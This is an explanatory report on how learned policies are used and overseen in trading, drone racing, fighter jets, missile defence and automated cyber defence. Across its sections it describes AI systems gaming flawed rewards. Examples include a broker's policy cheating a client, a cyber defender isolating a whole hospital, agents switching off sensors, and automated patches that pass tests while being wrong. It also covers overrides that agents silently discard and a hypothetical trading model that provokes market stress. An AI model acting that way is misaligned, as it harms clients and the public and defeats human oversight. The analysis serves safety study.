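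Reinforcement learning fits order execution well because the price the client gets, which serves as the reward, depends on many small decisions. JPMorgan announced in 2017 that its LOXM program had learned from real and simulated trades how to execute share orders, and the Canadian bank RBC launched a similar product, Aiden, in 2020. Both banks sell execution to clients, so their announcements are also advertising, and neither bank disclosed in them how much of each order the learned part controls.

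Nasdaq had to explain more about its system, because an American exchange needs the SEC's approval for a new order type. In 2023 the SEC approved an order type that waits briefly before it can trade. A model trained by reinforcement learning resets the length of the wait every 30 seconds, and the exchange's ordinary software then applies it within milliseconds, using a timer.

### Research and strategy design

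Trading firms are most open about their computers, partly because they want to attract staff. In October 2026, McMurray collected their claims in *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*. XTX Markets advertised more than 25,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most neural networks, and Jane Street advertised tens of thousands. Jane Street also had two cloud computing contracts reportedly worth a combined $19 billion.

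If each of XTX's GPUs performs 100 trillion operations a second, like the card in the earlier example, 25,000 of them could perform 9 × 10²² operations in a ten-hour night. A program with 10 microseconds to act could perform about a billion operations on one card. The slow loop would have 90 trillion times as much computation for deciding what the fast loop should do.

Some of this computing power goes into predicting prices. Jane Street wants a new data centre to train its own models, partly to make such forecasts, according to 杨's *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺*, a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg. The firm holds some positions for hours or weeks, so not all of those forecasts have to be fast. *JPMorgan is hiring high-frequency traders for a new 'AI Markets Lab'* (McMurray, 2026) describes a team at the bank that will work on both high-frequency and slower strategies under a professor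 who specialises in machine learning.

Trading firms mostly use language models for supporting work. In conference examples reported in *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* (Robinson, 2026), Citadel Securities used AI to flag internal projects that might run into trouble and Bridgewater used it to suggest research questions, neither of which involves placing orders.

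Researchers have also pre-trained models on streams of orders, much as language models learn from text. Microsoft's MarS uses such a model to generate orders for a simulated market. A firm could train an execution policy in such a simulator, but MarS is a research system and isn't evidence of what firms run live.

### One order through the layers

Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to sell 9,000 shares that are trading at about $20.

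1. Overnight, the broker trains an execution policy on past orders. The policy's reward depends on how the client's price compares with the average price of all trades in the same minutes.
2. In the morning, the policy decides how many shares to sell in each minute.
3. Within each minute, a small predictor watches the waiting orders and picks the moment to send each child order of 300 shares.
4. A chip checks that the child order is small enough and close to the current price, and sends it.

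An inspector could test the last two steps thoroughly and find nothing wrong. The fault is in the reward, because the average includes the broker's own sales.

Suppose other people trade 9,000 shares at $20.00 in a busy minute. If the policy sells 1,000 shares at $19.97 in that minute, the average price of all the trades is $19.997, and the client's price is 2.7 cents below it. The policy could sell the client's whole 9,000-share order this way in nine such minutes. If it waits instead for a quiet minute, when other people trade only 1,000 shares at $20.00, it can sell all 9,000 at $19.80. Those sales pull the average down to $19.82, so the client's price is only 2 cents below it. The second schedule scores better but costs the client an extra 17 cents a share, or $1,530.

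A policy that learned the second schedule would be gaming its specification. Limits like the ones Knight Capital lacked would not stop it, because each child order is small and close to the current price. ESMA also expects firms to apply limits to the parent order, but those would not stop it either, because the client did want to sell 9,000 shares.

An argument about only the fast part would not cover this failure, because the choice to sell in the quiet minute came from training.

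ESMA's guidance on algorithmic trading covers more than the fast part of a trading system. A machine-learning strategy can count as algorithmic trading if it influences orders without placing them, but a program that only suggests opportunities to a human trader does not, provided the trade itself isn't automated.

### Time for human review

People may have plenty of time to check the slow parts, as they did in this example. The broker had all night, and anyone who compared the sale price with the price just before the sale would have noticed the problem. EU rules also require firms to test an algorithm after any material change, and ESMA says firms should consider retesting after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component.

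People may not use the time well. A firm that retrains its models every night has to repeat the review every morning, and may decide that small changes don't need reviewing. ESMA warns that minor recalibrations can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. If each nightly update raised a program's maximum trade size by 0.5 per cent, the limit would be about 3.5 times as high after 250 trading days.

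Reviewers also have to understand what they are checking. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), about half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used. The survey covered the whole financial industry, and specialist trading firms probably know their own models better. But according to a summary by the law firm CMS, when the FCA examined a sample of those firms, it found that their compliance with the rules on algorithmic trading varied significantly.

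ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. A firm's compliance staff need at least a general understanding of the algorithms, which might not be enough to spot a badly chosen reward. More complex models will make this harder. Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, reports that people in the industry already see traditional validation methods under strain, though not specifically in trading.

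The EU's AI Act adds little for now. Its list of high-risk uses, which have to meet the strictest requirements, does not include algorithmic trading. The EU reviews that list every year.

### How much learning is live

Surveys suggest that AI is still rare in trading itself. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) counted 836 uses of AI among financial firms in the third quarter of 2025. Only ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading, together 1.6 per cent of the total. Nearly half of the 836 uses were still in development. Firms described 5 per cent of the uses as highly autonomous, with no human in the loop.

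The sample was poorly suited to finding the largest trading firms. Portugal and Malta supplied 44 per cent of the 728 responses, and a third of the respondents had ten employees or fewer. Only eight responses came from the Netherlands, where several of Europe's biggest high-frequency traders are based. Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* notes that the survey was voluntary and that ESMA did not consider it necessarily representative.

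Six days before presenting these figures, ESMA (2026) justified its new guidance by citing the "extended use of artificial intelligence in algorithmic trading". Both descriptions could be right if a few firms use machine learning heavily and account for much of the trading. A count of uses gives a chatbot at a small adviser the same weight as a model that trades billions of euros a day.

The Bank of England cites an International Monetary Fund finding that more than half of the patents filed by high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms now relate to AI. Patents are better evidence of what firms are researching than of what they run, and a firm might not patent its most profitable methods. By April 2026 the Bank was warning that firms were deploying AI in trading (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE flags AI risks in trading as adoption accelerates*).

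Outsiders can't tell how often a learned policy makes the final choice. Hudson River Trading attributes its algorithms to "advanced mathematical techniques", which could mean anything from a large regression to a neural network. Its rivals' GPUs show that those firms train large models, but a large model might place orders, supply one number to a hand-written rule, or only help researchers test ideas. Regulators are better placed to find out, because ESMA expects firms to keep detailed records of how they test their algorithms.

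### Shared models and data

If many firms use similar models, they may all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 20 firms each have a model that mistakenly sells $10 million of shares on one day in 100. If the mistakes are independent, mistaken sales average $2 million a day and rarely exceed $20 million. If all 20 firms use the same model, the average is unchanged, but on one day in 100 they sell $200 million together. Each firm's own tests would give the same result in both cases.

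Most of the AI uses in ESMA's survey were office tasks such as drafting and summarising. Outside developers had built 57 per cent of the AI models, and almost half of the firms named Microsoft as their main provider of AI infrastructure. The FCA warned in July 2026 that dependence on a few models and providers could create common points of failure. If a provider failed, many firms would lose their office tools at once, which is a different problem from many trading programs selling at once.

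The largest trading firms seem less likely to share a model, since they spend billions on training their own. But the Bank of England suggests that even without a common supplier, firms' positions could become more correlated if they train their models on the same data or settle on the same designs. It also suggests that AI could make markets less uniform by helping investment managers offer more customised strategies.

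Such herding would be an interaction failure. The Bank has also described a possible case of misalignment, in which a trading model learns that it profits from market stress and acts to make stress more likely. The Bank presents this as a risk from future, more autonomous models and gives no example of this happening.

The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) says the risks from AI are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms deploy more advanced systems. The committee asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is running simulations and working with regulators abroad to study how AI agents might affect trading, with a focus on herding. The results will depend on how closely the simulated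 agents resemble the models that firms keep secret.

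## Learned control in racing drones, fighter jets and missile defence

Trading firms rarely reveal whether a learned policy makes the last decision before an order goes out, but researchers who build racing drones do publish that kind of detail. In their drones, a small neural network chooses every movement without prior human approval. The US military now flies fighter jets with AI agents, and its engineers have studied where AI could fit into missile defence, but they disclose much less about how the software works.

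### Swift

Drone racers fly small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates, steering by the view from an onboard camera. In June 2022, an autonomous drone called Swift raced three human champions in a hangar near Zurich (University of Zurich, *Drone race*). *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) explains how Swift flew.

Swift's perception software turns camera images and motion readings into an estimate of where the drone is. A learned policy then receives 31 numbers. Fifteen describe the drone's position, velocity and orientation, twelve give the positions of the next gate's four corners, and four repeat the policy's last command. It outputs four numbers, which set the total thrust and how fast the drone should rotate about each of three axes. Ordinary control software converts these into commands for each motor.

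Swift's policy has two layers of 128 units and about 21,000 weights. One decision takes 8 milliseconds on the drone's processor, and new position estimates arrive 100 times a second. Swift takes about 40 milliseconds from sensing to command, compared with 220 for an expert human pilot.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with this reward at each step:

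reward = progress towards the next gate + keeping that gate in view + smooth control − penalty for crashing

The second term is included because the drone estimates its position better when it can see a gate. Training took 50 minutes on one workstation. The researchers then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, used it to correct the simulator's errors, and trained the policy a little more. In simulations with realistic noise or aerodynamics, policies trained without this correction could not finish a single lap.

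Swift won 15 of its 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. It lost four races by colliding with its opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower.

Human pilots plan about one gate ahead. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift optimises over a longer stretch, because the humans were faster at the start and end of the hardest manoeuvre but slower overall. If so, the planning happened in training, and the drone only applies the result.

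Swift depended on the track looking as it had in training, so a change in the lighting could make it fail. It had not been trained to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots can hit something at full speed and carry on. It also did not take its opponent into account. A human with a clear lead slows down to avoid crashing, but Swift flew for the fastest time whether it was ahead or behind. It was rewarded for speed, even though flying more slowly is sometimes the way to win a race. The designers knew about this small mismatch between the objective and what a racing team wants, and the worst possible result was a lost race or a broken drone.

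### Races with more than two drones

A team from Delft University of Technology has since won with an even smaller policy. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with three layers of 64 units that runs 500 times a second on the drone's flight-control chip. It commands the motors with no ordinary control software in between. In Abu Dhabi in April 2025, the drone knocked out three human world champions in a row, although neither drone recorded a finishing time in the final. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that no AI pilot had previously beaten a person at an international drone race.

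The Delft team trained several versions of the network and found that faster ones were less reliable. The most reliable took about 23 seconds to fly the course and succeeded in 88 per cent of 43 flights. The network that won the main time trial, at about 17 seconds, completed five of its seven flights. It crashed in the other two because hard turns pushed the accelerometer past its limit and the drone lost track of its own motion, a sensor failure unrelated to the policy's goal.

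The drone did worse in a race among four autonomous drones. It could not detect the others, and it flew into one while lapping it.

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) studied that problem directly in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. When four copies of a policy trained alone started a simulated race together, they had an 85 per cent chance of colliding at the first gate, because every copy took the same racing line. The failure came from the interaction between the copies, since each would have passed any test flown by itself.

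Four policies trained together avoided one another almost perfectly, but when one of them raced against copies of itself, it completed about 60 per cent of the course on average. The most reliable policy had trained against a varied league of opponents, including reckless ones and earlier versions of itself. It completed about 90 per cent of the course with four drones and 56 per cent with eight, though it had never trained with more than four. In five real one-against-one races, it finished every time, while a five-time Swiss champion completed 53 per cent of the distance on average.

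The league-trained drones also learned to block rivals and to give way when overtaking was unsafe, though nobody had programmed either behaviour. Both tactics depend on what other racers do, like the spoofing that simulated traders learned. Racing allows blocking, so here the tactics served the designers' purpose.

In simulated races, the policies that ignored their rivals crashed most of the time but also won most often. A buyer who counted only wins would choose them over the safer policy, and the same risk exists in any contest where only first place matters.

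Geles and colleagues used a motion-capture system to give each drone the positions of all the others. Their results therefore show that policies can learn to coordinate at 22 metres per second when they have good information, but not how well they would do with only a camera.

### The head-on gun attacks of 2020

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest of simulated dogfights between AI agents. The winning agent, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none.

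According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, the agent favoured turning towards its opponent at once, flying straight at it while firing, and veering away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. American pilots in training normally have to stay 500 feet apart and are not allowed to attack head-on.

Whether this was specification gaming depends on what the organisers wanted. The training rule exists because the bullets in a practice fight are imaginary and the aircraft are real. Consider some invented odds:

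| Tactic | Shoots down the enemy | Is shot down | Both collide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on attack | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Chasing from behind | 65% | 35% | 0% |

If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a collision 0, the head-on attack averages 0.5 and the chase 0.3, so an agent trained on that score should attack head-on. In a practice flight, where being "shot down" is harmless, the same choice carries a 10 per cent risk of killing real pilots. For a cheap uncrewed aircraft at war, a collision with an expensive enemy jet might count as a success.

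The tactic therefore looks like a correct solution under the contest's rules. It would be specification gaming if the organisers had wanted tactics that crewed aircraft could use but had left the value of the aircraft out of the score.

However, the programme's manager at DARPA suggested that the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" in the simulator, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). The agent also had perfect information about its opponent, which no real sensor provides. Aiming a gun at a jet approaching head-on leaves almost no time to correct an error, so this tactic may depend on perfect information more than a chase does.

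The agent also shot down the human pilot from behind in at least one fight, which counts against the idea that its success depended entirely on a fault in the simulator. A better test would be to retrain the agent with realistic sensor noise. If it still attacked head-on, the tactic would probably be sound, but if it stopped, it had been exploiting the simulation.

### AI agents in real fighters

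DARPA and the US Air Force moved these experiments into the air with the X-62A, a modified F-16. In 2023 AI agents flew it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025) reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the agent but never had to during the dogfights.

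If the aircraft were closing at that speed, the gap shrank by 1,760 feet a second, and a safety pilot had a little over a second to prevent a collision. At the 100-foot distance of the simulated attacks, the pilot would have had 57 milliseconds, about a quarter of an expert drone racer's reaction time. The real flights were safe partly because the aircraft stayed far enough apart for a human to intervene, so the flights did not test whether the head-on attack works.

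Software can enforce a minimum distance more quickly than a pilot can. Such a limit is usually a fixed rule that sits between the learned policy and the aircraft's controls and overrides any command that would break it. In a simplified form, the rule has to take over at this distance:

takeover distance = minimum separation + closing speed × time needed to turn away

If the minimum distance is 500 feet, the closing speed is 1,760 feet a second and turning away takes 1.5 seconds, the rule takes over at 3,140 feet. Someone can write the rule without understanding the policy, which makes it one of the best safeguards for an opaque system. In April 2026 engineers tested "enhanced safety rules" on the X-62A that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users, according to a caption in the U.S. Air Force's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

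A flight limit covers only what its designers thought of and the sensors can measure. It can keep two aircraft apart without ensuring that the policy is chasing the right one. An enemy who knew the limit could also fly straight at the autonomous jet to make the software turn it away. Military users may therefore want to relax the limits in combat, even though nobody has tested the policy without them.

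A tester's main complaint about the 2020 contest was that the agent had perfect information. The X-62A has now flown without it. D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that during the *HAVE HEAT* tests in April 2026, AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights. An intercept only requires reaching the target, which is simpler than fighting an opponent that is trying to win.

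In July DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 converted without changes to its core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can take control with a switch. Mock dogfights within visual range are now routine, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. The next aim is combat beyond visual range with several aircraft. James Valpiani, who was running the work at DARPA, said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform and whether people could trust it.

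These are tests, and the first operational aircraft are still on order. In June the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build its first drone wingmen, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed ones. Novelly (2026) reports in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* that six other companies will compete to develop the autonomy software. Buying the software separately should make it easier to replace a bad policy, but it could also put a policy with no safety record into an aircraft that has a long one.

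Less is public about these agents than about Swift. DARPA doesn't give the network size, reward function or training method for the agent in its F-16, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flying is learned and how much follows fixed rules.

### Machine learning in missile defence

Missile defence was highly automated long before modern machine learning. Patriot's automatic mode could select a target and fire at it, apparently by fixed rules, so a fully automatic defence does not necessarily use learned control.

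*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), by four students at the Naval Postgraduate School, examines where AI could help. The students divided an engagement into the steps of the "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They gave each step a share of the time an incoming threat allows, then simulated how long the whole chain would take. People make the decisions in the low-stress scenario, AI assists them in two moderate-stress scenarios, and the system is fully automated in the high-stress scenario.

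The study is a design exercise, so it is evidence of what these engineers thought worth automating, but it does not establish what any ship or battery uses. They left two tasks for future work, simulating several simultaneous engagements and getting better data on how quickly people decide. Both matter a great deal because a mass attack is the main argument for full automation.

Machine learning could do three rather different jobs in such a system.

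**Classification** means deciding whether a track is a missile, an aircraft or something harmless. A learned classifier outputs only a label, which leaves little room for it to pursue an aim of its own. The danger is that it will be wrong in conditions its training didn't cover. Correcting Swift's simulator required only 50 seconds of real flight data. Missile defenders can fire test targets, but they can't collect data from an enemy's next attack in advance, and the enemy may design decoys to fool the classifier.

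**Weapon assignment** means deciding which interceptors to fire at which missiles. People can write down the objective exactly:

expected damage = the sum, over all incoming missiles, of V × (1 − p)^n

The expected loss from a missile is V(1 − p)^n, where V is the value of what it would hit, p is the chance that one interceptor destroys it, and n is the number of interceptors assigned to it. For example, a defender might have three interceptors, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, against two missiles heading for targets worth 10 and 4. Firing two at the first missile and one at the second gives a total expected loss of 10 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.1. Firing one at the first and two at the second gives 3.36, and firing all three at the first gives 4.27.

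A computer can check every option in a case that small. With 20 missiles and 20 interceptors at different sites, there are about 10²⁶ possible assignments, and a learned policy might find a good one faster than a search would. The policy's opacity would matter less than usual, because ordinary software could use the formula to compare its answer with one from a simple hand-written method, then use whichever was better.

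That safeguard depends on the formula being right. Suppose the developers instead reward a policy for the share of its interceptors that hit. It has a 90 per cent chance of hitting one missile and a 40 per cent chance of hitting another. Firing once at each gives an average hit rate of 65 per cent, while ignoring the harder one gives 90, so the policy learns to let dangerous missiles through. The measure of a hit could also be wrong. A policy trained on the Army's generous 1991 count of intercepted Scuds would learn to explode interceptors near missiles without destroying the missiles.

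**Battle management** is the broadest of the three jobs. It includes deciding what to defend, when to change the level of automation and what the enemy may do next. Jones and colleagues write that most earlier work focused on collecting and combining data, and they see a new opportunity in using AI to develop options for commanders and predict the consequences. A long-range missile's flight may last long enough for a language model to do this kind of planning.

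Their scheme would give people the least control in the heaviest attacks. Automation helps most in those attacks, but they are probably also the least like anything in the training data. A crew that made all the decisions on quiet days would have had little practice at supervising the automatic system by the time it took over.

### Opaque policies and open-ended ones

Swift's policy is opaque, because nobody can tell what the drone will do by reading the policy's 21,000 weights. But it has few inputs, four outputs and a task that lasts only three laps, and this narrow scope can make it easier to examine than its opacity suggests.

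Many of Swift's 31 inputs can be calculated from the others. A situation can be described by 13 numbers, three each for the drone's position, velocity and orientation and four for its last command, plus which of the seven gates comes next. With ten values for each number, there are 70 trillion situations. The policy needs about 42,000 operations for each, so a processor that performs 100 trillion operations a second could compute all the responses in roughly eight hours. The values would be coarse, with positions about three metres apart in a 30-metre hall, and testers would still have to simulate where the commands led. But they could look for strange behaviour in every part of the course.

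| System | What the policy receives | Others it must react to | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | 31 numbers | None | The track's designer |
| League-trained racer | Its own state and its rivals' positions and velocities | Up to three in real races | The track's designer |
| Heron's dogfighter | Perfect simulated information | One | The contest's organisers |
| Planned combat beyond visual range | Data from several sensors | Several friends and enemies | A human commander, the software or both |

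Richer inputs can make a policy harder to examine. *SkyDreamer* (2025) trains a racing policy to fly directly from camera images, partly to depend less on human choices such as rewarding the drone for looking at gates. Each image that Delft's perception software analyses has 147,456 pixels, so no computer could list every possible image. The drone still has the same job, so its aims need not be broader, but testers can check a much smaller share of what it might see.

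Swift receives the next gate's position from ordinary software, so its designers can send it elsewhere by changing 12 numbers. If a policy instead learns to pick its own target, part of the goal moves into its weights, where goal misgeneralisation can occur. For example, an interceptor trained only against fighters using their afterburners might learn to chase the hottest object in view. It would pass every test against such fighters, but over a busy airport it would pursue an airliner. Flight limits would not prevent this, because the interceptor could fly safely until it attacked.

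Longer missions give a policy more chances to act on information it received earlier. Swift's policy has no memory except its last command, so it cannot carry a plan from one lap to the next. The league-trained racer has a memory, which helps it anticipate its rivals, and at least 30 times as many weights as Swift, but it runs for about 16 seconds at a time. An uncrewed jet on a patrol of several hours might need to remember which aircraft it had identified, how much fuel it had to keep in reserve and what its commander had said. A tester would then have to check long sequences of events as well as single situations.

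Some failures appear only when several learned policies fly together. Drones that raced safely alone collided at the first gate, and a group that had trained together coped badly with unfamiliar partners. Drone wingmen may have to fly with another company's aircraft even though neither company trained its software with the other's. The races show that friendly systems can interfere with each other when every copy makes the same choice, whereas the flash war argument concerns hostile systems provoking each other. Testing the planned teams would mean flying many combinations of aircraft and software, including versions that the Air Force had not yet bought when it approved the first one.

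## Cyber defence agents that learn and plan

A cyber defence agent with an administrator's password can do nearly anything to a network that the administrator can, whereas a racing drone's policy can only set the drone's thrust and rotation. The agent also often has seconds or minutes to decide. It is therefore harder to keep such an agent simple and bounded than a trading or missile defence system.

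### What an automated response can do

Defence software can respond to a suspected attack in several ways. The times below are rough because they depend on how fast the attack spreads.

| Response | Time to act | Harm if the software is mistaken | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a network address | Milliseconds to seconds | A customer or supplier can't connect | Remove the block |
| Disable an account | Seconds to minutes | Someone can't work | Restore the account |
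| Isolate a machine | Seconds to minutes | Other people lose whatever the machine provided | Reconnect it |
| Reconfigure a network | Minutes | Whole departments may lose a service | Restore the old settings, if someone saved them |
| Patch a program | Minutes to days | The program may break or slow down | Reinstall the old version, which still has the flaw |
| Wipe and reinstall a machine | Minutes | Unsaved work and evidence of the attack disappear | Impossible without a backup |

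Companies already automate some responses to cyber attacks. According to *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026), they use "playbooks", fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine without human approval when a known sign of attack appears. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning.

People used to have much more time to patch flaws. An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief cites an industry tracker of the average time between a flaw's disclosure and the first observed attack on it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall to one minute by 2028, though a projection from so few points could easily be wrong.

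A language model can write several pages of reasoning in a minute, so most of the responses in the table leave time for planning.

### The cost of patching in 2016

In August 2016 DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven automated systems attacked each other's programs and defended their own without human help. DARPA declared Mayhem, built by a Pittsburgh team, the preliminary winner (*“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge*, 2016). The systems predate modern language models and found flaws by feeding programs huge numbers of inputs and analysing their code mathematically.

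The designers of the scoring explain their choices in *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018). A program that does nothing is perfectly secure, so they could not reward security alone. Each round, a system's score for each program was:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and measured whether the program still worked and how much the patch had slowed it. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program that round and 1 if one did. Evaluation ranged from 1 to 2 and rewarded successful attacks on rivals. Installing a patch set availability to 0 for one round, because real services also have downtime when someone replaces their software.

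A system with no successful attacks of its own earned 2 points a round for a secure program and 1 for a compromised one. Patching a program lost the system 2 points immediately and gained it 1 for each later round in which the patch prevented a break-in. Rivals broke into only 20 of the 82 sets of programs. A system that patched all 82 would have lost 164 points and would have needed to prevent about eight rounds of break-ins on each of the 20 to recover them, even if every patch worked.

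*Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) describes a system that followed this strategy. The team had expected rivals to break into about 70 per cent of the programs, so its system patched everything it could. Of its 78 patches, ten broke the program and seven slowed it too much, although earlier tests had put the chance of either at under 2 per cent. The system lost about 17,000 points to downtime and finished third with 254,452.

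Shellphish later recalculated its score under other strategies, assuming its rivals would have played the same way. It would have come second if it had never patched, and first if it had patched only after launching its own attacks. A system that connected and then did nothing would have scored 255,678, slightly more than Shellphish's system did.

*The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) gives the winning team's view that if a patch added more than 5 per cent overhead, it could be better to keep running the flawed program.

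Other systems also harmed their own performance. Price and colleagues report that at least two teams badly slowed their own services with faulty patches. One system removed patches that worked well, because another program on the same computer was using so much processing power that everything looked slow. These failures came from software faults and poor estimates, and the teams themselves had written the strategies.

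The best example of specification gaming in the contest came from people. The organisers had added useless data and a pointless calculation to each program so that a small patch would not seem to add much to its memory use or running time. Some teams removed this padding and used the memory and time they saved for general-purpose defences, although the scoring was supposed to discourage these and favour fixing the actual flaw.

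### Learned defenders and their rewards

Researchers have since trained defenders with reinforcement learning, mostly in simulators. The CAGE challenges are the best-known series. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) explains that the first two used a small company network and the third a network of drones. In each, a "blue" defender learns to protect the network from a scripted "red" attacker.

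The results can look excellent. In *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a winning defender lost an average of only 8.09 points in 100 steps against its toughest attacker. In an average run, the attacker never took over the most important server.

However, a good score may not mean good defence if the reward is flawed. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) lists flaws in the second challenge's reward that could produce misaligned or poor policies. For example, a defender loses 0.1 points a step for an infected machine in the part of the network closest to the main server, the same as for an office computer far from it. The defender therefore has little reason to protect the closer machine until an attacker starts using that route, when it may be too late.

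The simulator was also faulty. *CybORG++* (2024) found that only some kinds of attack reliably triggered the penalty for an infected machine, so training could teach a defender to ignore the other kinds. This flaw made specification gaming possible, which is weaker evidence than an observed case of it.

### A defender that isolates a hospital

A hospital trains a defender for a network of 50 machines. The defender loses 1 point for each minute a machine is infected and 0.01 for each minute it keeps a machine isolated. One machine shows signs of an attack and has a 70 per cent chance of being infected. Each of the other 49 has a 2 per cent chance. A technician will arrive in an hour to check them all. For simplicity, infections don't spread before then, and an isolated machine no longer counts as infected.

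Suppose that an isolated machine really costs the hospital 0.5 points a minute, because staff can't look up prescriptions or test results.

| The defender's choice | Expected loss under the training reward | Expected loss to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Leave every machine connected | 101 | 101 |
| Isolate the suspicious machine | 59 | 89 |
| Isolate all 50 machines | 30 | 1,500 |

The trained defender isolates the whole hospital, because that gives it the best score. It should isolate a machine when:

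chance of infection × cost of an infected minute > cost of an isolated minute

The reward function leads the defender to isolate any machine with more than a 1 per cent chance of infection, but the hospital's real costs would justify isolation only above 50 per cent.

This is specification gaming, but the defender's reasoning is trivial. A hand-written rule based on the same reward values would make the same mistake, though an engineer could read its threshold. Training can also produce tricks that nobody thought to check for. For example, if the reward counts only infections that sensors detect, an agent can improve its score by switching off a sensor.

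A fixed limit can contain the damage without correcting the reward. If separate software lets the defender isolate at most three machines at a time, the defender can reduce the hospital's service by no more than 90 points in an hour.

### What an audit of CAGE 4 found

The fourth CAGE challenge is harder to exploit in this way, because its reward function penalises the defenders when simulated users lose work or can't reach a service. A team of agents protects a company network, and each can analyse, clean or restore machines. Rice and colleagues reran KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders that researchers most often use for comparison.

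They found that every order to restore a machine loses one point, whether or not the simulator carries it out. The published reward tables don't mention this penalty. Restoring a machine takes five steps, and if an agent receives another order during that time, the simulator discards it without reporting an error. The penalty made up 41.4 per cent of KEEP's total loss and about 40 of the 51 points by which H-MARL Expert beat KEEP, so most of the apparent difference in skill came from ordering fewer restorations.

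Both defenders check whether an agent is busy before giving it an order, so they weren't penalised for discarded orders. But training a defender without that check would partly reward it for avoiding an unlisted penalty.

The discarded orders are more worrying for human supervision. Rice and colleagues added a scripted supervisor that could see every infection and order an agent to restore the machine. Against an attacker focused on causing damage, only 60.5 per cent of its orders took effect with KEEP and 35.8 per cent with H-MARL Expert, mostly because the agents were busy. When the supervisor waited until an agent was free, about 99 per cent took effect. A person supervising a real system could have the same problem, and would find an override much less useful if they couldn't tell whether it had worked.

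The results also depended heavily on the attacker. KEEP lost about 187 points against the standard attacker and 1,116 against the one that concentrated on damage. A defender's performance against one scripted attacker is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform against another.

### Automated responses that broke working computers

Automated responses have also harmed real systems. In April 2010 an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to wrongly flag svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs, as a virus. Many computers running one version of Windows XP automatically quarantined the file, then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. In January 2023 a faulty rule in Microsoft's Defender deleted program shortcuts from customers' computers.

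In both cases the software detected a threat that wasn't there and responded as its makers intended. These errors were more like the Patriot system's mistake about the Tornado than CrowdStrike's faulty update, which crashed computers without identifying anything as an attack.

None of these incidents involved a misaligned learned defender. This is only weak evidence that learned defenders are safe, because companies have mostly relied on fixed rules for automatic responses.

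### The 2025 AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest tested systems built around language models. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account, explains that the 2016 programs ran on a simplified computer design DARPA made for that contest, whereas the new systems had to find and fix flaws in real open-source software. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them.

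*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final, in which seven systems worked on 53 projects for about 143 hours in total. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Atlantis won with 392.8 points, nearly 80 per cent more than the runner-up. The systems also found 25 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted and patched 12 of them.

Reliability explained much of the gap between the teams. Two strong systems scored little in the later stages, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another system stopped working when its main computer ran out of memory. These ordinary software faults caused the systems to do too little rather than too much.

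The patches are better evidence of the risks of letting such agents change software. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler agents the known flaws and had experts check every patch that passed the automatic tests. The experts found that 38 to 46 per cent of these patches were wrong. Some stopped the crash without correcting the underlying mistake. Others changed what the program did. For example, one made the program alter links in files that it was only supposed to check for safety. The contest's two highest-scoring systems did better, but 16 to 21 per cent of their submitted patches were wrong.

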